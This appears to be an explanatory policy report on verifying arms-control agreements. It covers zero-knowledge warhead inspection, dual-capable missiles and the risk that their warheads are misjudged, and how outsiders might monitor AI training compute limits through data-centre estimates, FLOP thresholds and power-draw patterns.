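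A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors behind it. Dense parts block more neutrons than light ones, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with the opposite of the count that the reference warhead would produce.

Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,000 counts, and the reference warhead lets through enough neutrons to give 300 counts at one position. The host preloads that detector with 700. If the test warhead matches, it adds 300, and the inspector reads about 1,000. The same happens at every other position, so the inspector sees a uniform array. If a fake lets through 450 at that position, the detector reads 1,150, and the excess of 150 is nearly five times the typical random variation of 32.

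The preload has to vary at random, as a real measurement would. If it were always exactly 700, only the 300 counts from the warhead would vary, and an inspector could estimate that number from the size of the scatter.

A dishonest host might preload the detectors to match a fake. To guard against this, the protocol has the host prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the reference warhead and which on the test item. If the host has prepared one set to suit the fake, there is an even chance that the inspector will use it on the real warhead, where the mismatch will show. Over five independent rounds, the chance of catching the host would be 31 in 32, or about 97 per cent.

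The detectors need no electronics. They contain liquid droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, and the inspectors count the bubbles. The 2014 paper tested the scheme only in computer simulations of a non-nuclear object. Removing some of the object's tungsten produced a visible discrepancy.

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) then built a version of the system, which they describe in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They used patterns of steel and aluminium cubes in place of warheads. Matching patterns gave uniform readings, and the system detected patterns that differed.

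A fake could still pass if it blocked neutrons as a real warhead does but contained different isotopes, for example plutonium unsuitable for weapons. To detect such fakes, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a technique that sends high-energy photons through the warhead and then into a foil whose composition the host keeps secret. The radiation that comes back depends on the isotopes in both, so the inspector can compare two warheads without learning what is in either. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tried it on mock warheads containing depleted uranium and could distinguish the genuine pattern from fakes.

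No published experiment has used either method on real warheads. A slight misalignment could make a genuine warhead fail, and the resulting pattern would reveal something about its design. The hardest problem may be finding a reference warhead known to be genuine, because the comparison shows only that two objects match. If the reference is a fake, every identical fake will pass. Inspectors could pick a reference at random from a deployed missile, since a country probably would not rely on fakes for deterrence, and then keep it under seal. That would require more access than New START gave them.

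### What replaced the inspections

No new inspections have replaced those under New START, which the United States and Russia halted in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported "handshake deal" under which the United States and Russia would do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a future agreement. By the end of that period there was little sign of progress. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow had offered to extend the treaty's limits, but Washington declined to hold talks under the current conditions. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*,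 reported that Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in late September that negotiations should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time.

*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from Russian state media, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Such a general agreement does not give inspectors access to a missile base.

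The United States and Russia now depend on national technical means. They can still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the reentry vehicles on each missile. Either country could add warheads to its existing missiles. The United States could also turn its converted B-52Hs back into nuclear bombers. Parthemore and Dill urged it to keep nuclear and conventional bombers distinguishable if it did so, by appearance or separate basing, even without a treaty that required it.

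## Dual-capable missiles in service today and the dispute over their danger

No treaty in force limits the missiles that most resemble Lance. China's DF-26 and Russia's Iskander and Oreshnik are dual-capable, and the United States plans to put nuclear cruise missiles on vessels that now carry only conventional ones. Without inspections or agreed markings, outsiders have to infer which warhead a missile carries from satellite images, official statements and the habits of the units that operate it. Scholars disagree about how dangerous a wrong inference would be.

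### China's DF-26

The DF-26 is a Chinese truck-launched ballistic missile that can reach American forces on Guam. The table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists about 300 launchers, a range of 4,000 kilometres and 100 nuclear warheads. If those figures are right and each missile takes one warhead, at least 200 launchers must be without a nuclear warhead at any time. The warhead figure is an uncertain estimate, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of DF-26s that will have a nuclear mission among the main uncertainties in forecasting China's arsenal.

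Crews can change the warhead without changing the missile. The Washington Times describes a US Defense Intelligence Agency photograph of a DF-26 with a hinged door for loading either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The agency called this feature "unique among China's nuclear capable systems". Parthemore and Dill cite an exercise in which Chinese missile troops switched between conventional and nuclear missions.

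The DF-26 seems to have completely replaced the older DF-21 in the nuclear role, which has probably made satellite images less useful. China built separate nuclear and conventional versions of the DF-21. Acton explains that one nuclear version travelled in a flat-topped canister on a tractor and trailer, while the conventional versions travelled in a long-nosed canister on a one-piece truck. (Little is publicly known about what a later nuclear version looked like.) An analyst who identifies a DF-26 launcher still doesn't know whether its warhead is nuclear or conventional.

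China has traditionally kept nuclear and conventional missiles in separate brigades, so an analyst who knew a missile's home base could infer its role. In 2020, Acton could not tell whether China would do the same with the DF-26. Mixed brigades would save money and make better use of the swappable warhead, but analysts could no longer infer a missile's role from its base.

In peacetime, a DF-26 on the road probably has no nuclear warhead, because China is thought to store nearly all of its warheads away from the launchers. In a crisis, the best evidence that a launcher had received one would be a meeting with a vehicle that transports nuclear warheads. American satellites might miss that meeting. A leaked Chinese military textbook from 2004 recommends moving missiles at night, under cloud or between satellite passes.

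### Russia's Iskander and Oreshnik

Iskander is a short-range system that the Russian army uses to fire both ballistic and cruise missiles. Like Lance units, Iskander units do not need to keep nuclear warheads with their launchers. According to *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025), a separate organisation, the 12th GUMO, stores the warheads and would send a convoy to meet the Iskander unit in the field if Moscow ordered a nuclear launch. Troops there would attach the warheads to the missiles and then load the missiles onto the launchers. An observer who saw the convoy would have strong evidence of nuclear preparations, but one who saw only the launchers could infer almost nothing about warheads.

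Nearly all of Russia's shorter-range nuclear delivery systems are dual-capable, so counting one warhead for each would overstate the arsenal. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 1,794 warheads for these systems, but they have little confidence in the figure. They have seen no sign that Russia normally keeps these warheads attached to missiles. In December 2024 President Putin called for keeping the shorter-range nuclear forces on "constant alert", but it was unclear whether he meant the warheads or only the launchers.

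Two deployments show how hard it is to tell from a base whether nuclear warheads are present. Russia has Iskanders in Kaliningrad, its enclave on the Baltic, along with renovated bunkers that look suitable for nuclear warheads. Acton points out that the bunkers could be meant for bringing in warheads quickly during a crisis. Russia also reportedly sent Iskanders to Belarus in 2023. Putin has said that Russian nuclear weapons are already there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026). But Kristensen and colleagues describe a nuclear storage site in Belarus as only nearing completion in 2026, so it is unclear where any warheads would be.

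Oreshnik has a much longer range, probably around 3,500 kilometres when carrying several warheads, so the INF Treaty would have banned it. Lewis describes it as the first two stages of an intercontinental missile with a new payload section, which holds either up to six nuclear warheads or containers of small metal projectiles. Russia fired one with 36 inert projectiles at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. *Russia’s May 2026 Nuclear Exercise* (Schneider, 2026) mentions another Oreshnik strike, near Kyiv, among the threatening actions that surrounded the exercise.

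President Lukashenko of Belarus announced in December 2025 that Oreshnik had arrived in his country. Lewis and two colleagues used his remarks and satellite images to identify a likely base, a disused airfield five kilometres from the Russian border. Their main evidence was a rebuilt railhead of a kind that Russia's strategic missile force uses and that army units such as Iskander brigades generally lack. They took it as a sign that the base was meant for a nuclear-capable missile. The railhead is good evidence of capability, but it doesn't show whether any warheads have been delivered. In September 2026 Ukraine's intelligence chief said that units of Russia's Oreshnik-equipped 101st Missile Brigade were in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*), but this also left their warheads unknown.

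### The planned American cruise missile

The new American missile, known as SLCM-N, does not exist yet. The first Trump administration proposed it in 2018 and the Biden administration tried to cancel it, but Congress kept paying for it and set the 2034 deadline. The Congressional Research Service reported in February 2025 that the choice of warhead had not been decided. Congress had first specified a version of the W80-4, a warhead designed for an air-launched missile, and then allowed the Pentagon to choose another.

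Attack submarines or surface ships would carry the missile. Since the Navy retired its nuclear Tomahawks, other countries have had good reason to assume that every cruise missile on an American vessel is conventional. They will no longer have good reason to assume this about any vessel that can carry the new missile, even if it comes only in a nuclear version. Acton expects the ambiguity to be "acute and probably irresolvable" when one ship or submarine carries both kinds of weapon. Johnny Wolfe, the admiral in charge of the Navy's strategic programmes, told Congress in 2024 that the Navy would have to be very careful to keep the nuclear and conventional missions separate. Separate procedures might prevent mistakes by American crews, but they would not help a foreign observer who cannot see inside the launch tubes.

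### How the CIA misjudged the missiles in Cuba

Acton begins with how analysts can go wrong. They may not know that a nuclear warhead exists for a missile. They may confuse two similar missiles, or correctly identify a dual-capable missile but have no evidence about its warhead. They may find one version of a weapon and assume the other versions are the same.

The CIA made this last mistake in 1962. The Soviet Union had two types of coastal-defence cruise missile in Cuba, the conventional SSC-2B and the nuclear SSC-2A. Both were based on the same air-launched missile and had nearly identical airframes, although their launchers and guidance systems differed somewhat. American U-2 aircraft photographed four working sites, and analysts correctly identified the missiles there as SSC-2Bs. The SSC-2As were still in crates, and without detailed pictures of them, the analysts concluded that they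 were also SSC-2Bs.

New evidence does not always correct such a mistake. Analysts tend to read it in light of what they already believe and give too much weight to their first estimate. If they are confident in a conclusion, they may also stop asking for more photographs.

President Kennedy's advisers made the opposite mistake about some Soviet aircraft in Cuba. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that if there were nuclear warheads for the ballistic missiles, "you must assume" there were some for the aircraft too. He was right about the IL-28 bombers but wrong about the MiG-21 fighters, which Kennedy himself doubted had nuclear bombs. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) describes some American officials making similar worst-case assumptions about China's nuclear policies today because they lack better information.

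The mistake about the cruise missiles mattered because the United States was preparing to invade, and Soviet troops might have fired nuclear weapons that the invaders did not know about. Acton adds that Kennedy and his advisers probably knew that Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear rockets, so they could have expected some risk of a nuclear response. But the cruise missiles could have hit American ships at sea and the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, which would have made it harder to confine a nuclear exchange to Cuban soil.

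### From a misjudgement to escalation

In a war over the western Pacific, the United States might mistake nuclear DF-26s for conventional ones and destroy them. Chinese leaders might then think the United States had begun to eliminate their nuclear force. They might respond by making threats, attaching warheads to more missiles or, at worst, using nuclear weapons on a limited scale.

A false negative can also make a state miss a warning. During the Berlin crisis of 1958–59, the Soviet Union moved nuclear missiles to East Germany to show its resolve, and President Eisenhower probably never heard about it. A government that believes its opponent has ignored a nuclear signal may send a stronger one. Dual-capable weapons make this more likely, because the opponent may see the deployment and mistake it for a conventional one.

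In a false positive, a state mistakes conventional missiles for nuclear ones. If China dispersed conventional DF-26s to protect them, for example, the United States might take them for nuclear missiles and put its own nuclear forces on alert. Chinese leaders, knowing that their missiles were conventional, would see an unprovoked nuclear threat and respond to it. The American alert of 1973 probably began partly with a false positive of this kind. Acton accepts that such a mistake could instead make a state more cautious. He distinguishes mistakes from doubt, because leaders who accept that they do not know what a missile carries may hold back from attacking it. But he thinks most leaders settle on an assumption.

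Most of the debate before Acton's report concerned a missile already in flight. He thinks that ambiguity before launch is probably worse, for these reasons:

- After a launch, leaders have minutes and can do little except wait or fire nuclear weapons, so they will probably wait. Before a launch, the ambiguity can last for weeks, and they have many milder options that they are more likely to take.
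- A false negative after launch adds little danger, because the nuclear explosion that follows would cause escalation anyway. Before launch, it can lead a state into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.
- Only the United States and Russia can order a nuclear response before incoming warheads land, though China may be working towards this. Any nuclear-armed state can misread a missile or aircraft that is waiting to be used.

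### The Atlantic Council's reply

In *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Kroenig and Massa (2021) argue that such fears rest mostly on a weak idea, "use it or lose it". This is the idea that a state will fire its nuclear weapons first if it expects to lose them. They call this a false dilemma because leaders could instead negotiate, surrender, retaliate with conventional or cyber weapons, send submarines to sea, disperse their missiles or raise their nuclear alert level. They argue that a nuclear first strike would be worse than any of these, because an opponent such as the United States could absorb it and retaliate. Even a small strike would invite the disarming attack the state was trying to prevent.

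They also doubt that a state would have time to respond. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour, detected 100 kilometres away, arrives in six minutes. In that time the defender would have to identify the aircraft, reach its leaders, get a decision and launch. Many American aircraft are stealthy, so there might be no warning at all.

They think ambiguity may even make war less likely. An attacker who cannot tell which of China's 300 or so DF-26 launchers are nuclear has to destroy all of them to be sure, which makes a disarming strike less tempting. An attacker may also leave dual-capable missiles alone for fear of the consequences. A state that is losing its nuclear forces may give in instead of escalating.

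Finally, Kroenig and Massa cite past conflicts in which dual-capable weapons were used and nuclear war did not follow. Soviet pilots fought American B-29s over Korea while American leaders were making nuclear threats. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States attacked Iraq with B-52s and Tomahawks, and Iraq did not respond with its chemical weapons. Iraq fired Scuds, which could carry chemical warheads, at Israel, and Israel did not respond with nuclear weapons. India has used nuclear-capable Mirage aircraft in several clashes with Pakistan since 1999. Kroenig and Massa conclude that the United States should keep building dual-capable weapons and planning to strike those of its opponents.

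### What the absence of a disaster can show

The two sides are partly arguing about different situations. The six-minute calculation concerns a weapon already in flight, and Acton agrees that a nuclear response is unlikely at that point. Kroenig and Massa argue persuasively that a deliberate first strike would usually be a terrible choice. But several of the alternatives they prefer, such as dispersing missiles and raising alert levels, are steps that Acton fears an opponent would misread, so a leader who rejects nuclear war at every stage can still frighten the other side.

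Kroenig and Massa's claim that ambiguity deters is also in tension with their claim that it is safe. An attacker who spares dual-capable missiles for fear of escalation must believe that escalation is possible. The two recognise this tension and advise Washington not to rely on such fears for deterrence.

Since Kroenig and Massa wrote, Russia has fired Iskanders and several other dual-capable missiles in the war in Ukraine. Debris confirmed in early 2026 that these included the 9M729, whose range helped to end the INF Treaty. No nuclear state has responded with nuclear weapons, but Ukraine has none, and Iraq had none in 1991. Kroenig and Massa acknowledge that there has never been a large war between nuclear powers, or a case in which dual-capable weapons could plausibly have disarmed a nuclear power.

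Suppose that ten comparable crises have passed without nuclear war. If each had a 50 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war because of a misjudged warhead, the chance of getting through all ten would have been less than one in a thousand. If the risk had been 5 per cent per crisis, the chance would have been 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. The clean record would therefore be strong evidence against the higher risk but almost none against the lower one, which would still be alarming. If the past crises were milder than the next one, the record would be even weaker evidence about the danger ahead.

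The record supports the first half of Acton's argument better than the second. Governments do misjudge ambiguous weapons, as they did in 1962 and almost certainly in 1973, but no known misjudgement has led to nuclear use. The invasion of Cuba that would have tested the danger never happened.

### When a state prefers ambiguity

Better sensors would not resolve the ambiguity if a missile's owner wants to preserve it. One motive for building dual-capable missiles is to save money, since one costs less than two specialised missiles. Another is to deter attack. Some Americans suspect that China mixes its forces so that an attack on its conventional missiles would risk hitting nuclear ones. Chinese experts generally deny that this was the plan, and the separate brigades are evidence for their view. But two Chinese scholars, Li Bin and Tong Zhao, write that China is "now discovering that such entanglement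 is potentially useful" and is reluctant to undo it.

Other governments also see advantages in keeping opponents uncertain. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, reportedly favoured a low-yield weapon that could respond "without visible generation", meaning without preparations an enemy could see. In November 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti quoted Belarus's foreign minister as saying that Oreshnik can carry nuclear weapons and is extremely powerful even without them.

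Acton proposes that the United States, Russia and China privately tell one another how their nuclear and conventional weapons differ in appearance or deployment. But he recognises that a country which fears for the survival of its nuclear missiles will not want to help an opponent identify them.

An owner that wants to end the ambiguity can sometimes do so easily. In 1978 American aircraft photographed Soviet MiG-23s in Cuba, but analysts could not tell whether they were an export model or a version with a nuclear role, because the differences, in engine parts and weapon fittings, did not show from the air. In February 1979 the Cuban armed forces' magazine printed high-quality photographs, probably on Soviet instructions, and the CIA identified the aircraft as the conventional model. In a crisis, an owner might not want to provide such evidence, or might have only hours to do so.

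## An AI computing cluster: what an outsider can see and what stays hidden

Outsiders can learn a great deal about how large an AI cluster is. But good photographs, which settled the question of Cuba's MiG-23s, could not show whether the cluster is training a restricted model.

### Measuring a data centre in Texas

Stargate Abilene is a data centre of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry updated in November 2026, estimates that the site has 824 megawatts of power for its computers and 1.02 million H100-equivalents of computing power. Only one of the 96 sites in Epoch AI's directory has more.

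Epoch AI estimated the Abilene site's power from its cooling equipment, as it did at other sites. Satellite images show rows of chillers with 24 fans each, which Epoch can compare with the specifications it has for hundreds of commercial cooling products. It expects a power estimate to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 per cent of the time.

Other records narrowed the range. Crusoe, the company that built the site, had published figures for the site's power and chips. An application for an air-pollution permit included blueprints. The substations and gas turbines indicated roughly how much electricity the site could draw. Epoch arrived at six estimates of each building's total power, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. About 103 of those megawatts go to the computers and the rest mostly to cooling.

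Epoch infers which chips are inside from what each company has bought, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. At Abilene it expects two recent Nvidia models, the B200 and B300. A building would hold roughly 50,000 of these chips, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100.

It is harder to tell when a building starts operating. In March 2026, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above, though fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two. Epoch AI had estimated that they would be running by 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings, and Epoch moved its estimate to late May, according to its *Changelog*. In September, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. Nobody has confirmed that the last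 two buildings have opened. Epoch assumes they opened around 1 November because they seemed to be about seven months behind Building 3.

Oracle's statements corrected Epoch's estimate, but outside evidence can also show that a company's claim is wrong. Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2, his AI company's site in Memphis, had reached one gigawatt. According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, a satellite image published by Epoch showed enough cooling for only about 350 megawatts. The site has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated its capacity at 946 megawatts in June 2026. Chip counts in a securities filing agreed with the estimates based on cooling and power equipment.

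These methods work best on big sites whose owners are not hiding them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch also counted a tent at Meta's Prometheus site as an AI building until an industry expert said it was not. Epoch's directory has grown quickly. By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

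Even a perfect estimate of a site's size would not show how its users divide it. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and Musk's SpaceXAI all use Colossus 2. Epoch often cannot tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are secret.

### Same chips, different work

An accelerator is very good at multiplying large grids of numbers. Answering a question with a finished model takes a long series of these multiplications. In training, the chips do the same and then work backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change. Weather and molecular simulations also rely heavily on this kind of arithmetic, though many need more precise numbers than AI does, and recent AI chips process those numbers more slowly. The operator can switch from one kind of work to another by loading different software and data, without touching the chips.

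Traffic between chips differs greatly between training a model and using it to answer customers. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips each calculate changes to the weights and then combine them, usually after every step. For a model with a trillion weights, a full set of changes is about 2 terabytes at two bytes per weight, whereas a thousand-word answer to a customer is a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest exploiting this difference by giving groups of, say, 128 chips fast links within the group but only slow links to everything outside it.

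All this traffic runs through cables inside the building, so it does not appear in satellite images. The chips' power draw also changes, which a meter at the site might register, but the chillers and substations look the same.

Colossus 1, an older site in Memphis, comes close to a natural experiment. According to measuredai's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, its owner xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Nvidia described it as the largest AI training cluster in the world when it opened in 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the site's computing power, more than 220,000 chips. Anthropic said this would directly improve capacity for paying users of its Claude models, so a cluster that its owner had presented as a training machine would now support inference.

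Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* assumes that Anthropic had moved in by 1 June. A satellite image from 15 June showed no major change since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. This is an imperfect test of whether satellite images can reveal a change of use, because xAI may already have been serving customers there and Anthropic may do some training. But a different company had taken over the whole site, and Epoch knew this only from the announcement.

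Workers had begun replacing Colossus 1's chillers with cooling towers the previous autumn, which changed the site's appearance. Epoch cut its estimate from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 for a few weeks and then restored it. An analyst looking for a change of workload could easily have wrongly inferred one from those images.

### What makes a training run restricted

Suppose an agreement bans any training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. The total has to include all the computation used to train one model's weights, from the first pass over a huge collection of text to the last adjustment, whichever chips perform it. Five runs of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, each for a different model, would be allowed even though together they use four times the threshold, while a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP would be a violation. To tell these cases apart, an inspector has to know which computations went into which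 model.

No treaty sets such a limit yet. Scher and Thiergart leave the number open, as does Daley in the hypothetical US–Chinese agreement. Scher and Thiergart would prefer that countries approve a safety case, a reasoned argument that a particular system is safe, before anyone builds the system. They use a computation threshold as a stand-in because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to specify the better rule.

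The laws that use thresholds mostly impose duties of disclosure and safety:

| Law | Threshold | What a developer above it must do | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Report the training and safety tests to the government | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the EU, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | In force |
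| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish information about safety, report serious incidents | In force |

New York and Illinois have enacted laws with similar duties, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies can check the companies' claims.

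None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. An outsider who proved that a company had used 10^27 FLOP would show that it had certain duties, but would still need to find out whether it had met them.

California may go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, not yet law, for binding standards and for powers to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap would be even harder to check from a distance than a FLOP limit, because compliance would depend on what the AI is working on as well as how much computation it uses.

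The rescinded American order contained one rule that satellites could have helped to enforce. It concerned a cluster's capability, unlike the order's rule for training runs, which concerned use. Owners had to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal links and a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. Epoch estimates Abilene's peak at about 2 × 10^21, twenty times the threshold, so even a large error would not have changed whether the rule applied.

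### What a cluster could have done

Take 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of peak, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

At a combined 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, 100,000 chips take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days. The last column below assumes 1.4 kilowatts per chip, based on Epoch's figures for the first 100,000 H100s at Colossus 1.

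| Threshold | Time with 100,000 chips | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Power for those chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 290 days | 7,900 | 11 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 29 days | 790 | 1.1 MW |

A small cluster of 1,000 such chips, even running at full speed for a year, cannot perform more than about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. An observer who is confident of the number of chips and the opening date can therefore conclude that a year-old site of this size did not complete a 10^26 FLOP run by itself, though it might have contributed to one.

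The bound is almost useless for a large site. AI developers often train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed of the chips. With 8-bit training, again at 40 per cent of peak, Abilene's first building could have reached 10^26 FLOP within 12 days of opening in September 2025. The whole site could now do it in about 34 hours. If Epoch's estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, it would take between 25 and 48 hours, which makes no practical difference.

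Going by Epoch's construction timeline, Abilene could have performed roughly 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP between its opening and 1 December 2026, enough for 120 training runs at the 10^26 threshold. It could instead have spent all that time answering questions from ChatGPT users. An operator could also complete a 10^26 run in a year with 0.4 per cent of the site while customers used the rest. Better satellite images would improve the estimate of the site's capacity, but would not show how much of it went to training and how much to answering users.

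### When most of the training is inference

An inspector who could see the chips working might hope to separate training from inference. Reinforcement learning makes that less useful. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, developers first train a model on text and then use reinforcement learning to teach it, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A typical cycle in this second stage goes as follows:

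1. The model produces many attempts at a problem.
2. A program or another model scores them.
3. The training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
4. The chips that produce attempts receive the new weights, and the cycle starts again.

The first step is inference. The chips do much the same work as when they write answers for customers.

By a common rule of thumb, producing one token (a word or part of a word) takes about two operations per weight, and training on one token takes about six. If the developer trains on every attempt, inference accounts for 2 of every 8 operations, or 25 per cent. If the developer produces eight attempts of equal length for every one it trains on, inference takes 16 operations for every 6 of training, or 73 per cent of the total. Scoring the attempts may add more. Inference tends to use chips less efficiently than training,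 so its share of the chips' time is usually even higher.

A developer could therefore do much of the computation for a restricted run at a site that only runs inference, and send the results to a smaller site that updates the weights. The first site would occasionally need to receive new weights, but its chips would not have to exchange changes to the weights after every step. The slow external links that Scher and Thiergart suggest would hinder this arrangement less than they would hinder ordinary training. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover inference and these later stages of training.

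California's definition counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning toward a model's total. But an inspector applying it would have to know why a chip was producing text, because the same text might go to a customer or back into training.

Reinforcement learning has also become more important since governments first wrote these thresholds. The best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. This acceleration roughly coincides with the spread of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing alone does not prove that they caused it.

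### Better algorithms, smaller runs

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a threshold of 10^26 operations would miss much of its own work. Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of the number of operations had typically been too high.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, and that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation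 look less self-serving, but outsiders cannot check the comparison while other companies keep their figures secret.

The disclosure also showed how little outsiders could infer about individual runs. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* Anthropic's clarification that the figure included reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who estimates the compute used in training runs from chip numbers and prices, had put the first training stage for one family of Claude models at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He revised his estimate after the disclosure.

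backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that depend on monitoring computation. One proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public, on the assumption that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If strong models need less computation than its designers thought, an unmonitored cluster could catch up sooner.

Nesov was less pessimistic. Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so its strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms have since made training three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. This is a reasonable defence of thresholds for now, but it depends on how quickly algorithms improve. If efficiency tripled every year, in two more years training an equivalent model would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could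 complete in 32 days.

Negotiators could lower the threshold to keep pace, but with each reduction a smaller cluster would be enough to break the limit. A violator willing to train for a year would need about 11 megawatts to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only about one to reach 10^25. A one-megawatt site would go unnoticed among the many smaller data centres that Epoch does not yet cover. Lower limits would also cover more ordinary commercial training, and inspectors would have more permitted runs to examine.

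### Spreading a run across several sites

Scher and Thiergart warn that a violator might also split a large training run among several sites of around 5,000 chips each. One such site would need 19 months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Twenty of them, with 100,000 chips in total, could in principle do it in 29 days, or in 58 if slow connections between the sites halved their useful speed. Each site would draw about 7 megawatts.

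Developers with nothing to hide have good reasons to train at a few big sites, where the links between chips are fast. Scher and Thiergart expect a ban to change this, because a state trying to cheat would prefer sites too small to attract attention. An observer could then calculate that each of twenty small sites lacked the computing power to complete a training run alone, even while the twenty together were breaking the agreement. To detect this, the observer would have to add up the computing power of every site the state might be using, including any the observer had not found.

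For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, starting at the few factories that make them, than search for secret buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. They want states to account for how every known data centre is used, and to check separately that nobody has hidden sites or large scattered collections of chips.

Operators hold much of the information needed for such an account. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures for how the company divides its computing power. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that every AI company log the chip-hours behind each workload and publish a summary.

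## Telling AI training from other work by its power draw

An inspector who relies on a company's logs has to trust the people who wrote them. But a large training run makes the power draw of thousands of chips rise and fall together, and an inspector with a meter on the supply cable might recognise this pattern without the operator's help. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged it "likely difficult" to classify chip activity from power consumption and similar measurements if a state was trying to cheat. Researchers have since tried it on real chips and in simulations, with better results than that judgement suggested, although nobody has tested the methods against a state.

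### The rhythm of a training run

Chips train a model in a long series of steps. A typical step in a large run goes roughly as follows:

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the real text.
2. In the backward pass, they calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation.
3. The chips exchange their results and combine them.
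4. They update the weights and start on the next batch.

During training, the chips draw close to full power in the forward and backward passes, and much less while they exchange results. They work "in near lockstep", according to *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for steadying the power supply of AI equipment. Because they pause together, their dips in power add up instead of cancelling out.

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modelled this cycle to study its effect on the electricity grid. In their model, the cycle repeats about once a second, computing takes up 55 to 80 per cent of it, and power falls by about 30 per cent during the exchange. The demand of a cluster that draws 100 megawatts while computing would therefore swing by about 30 megawatts about once a second.

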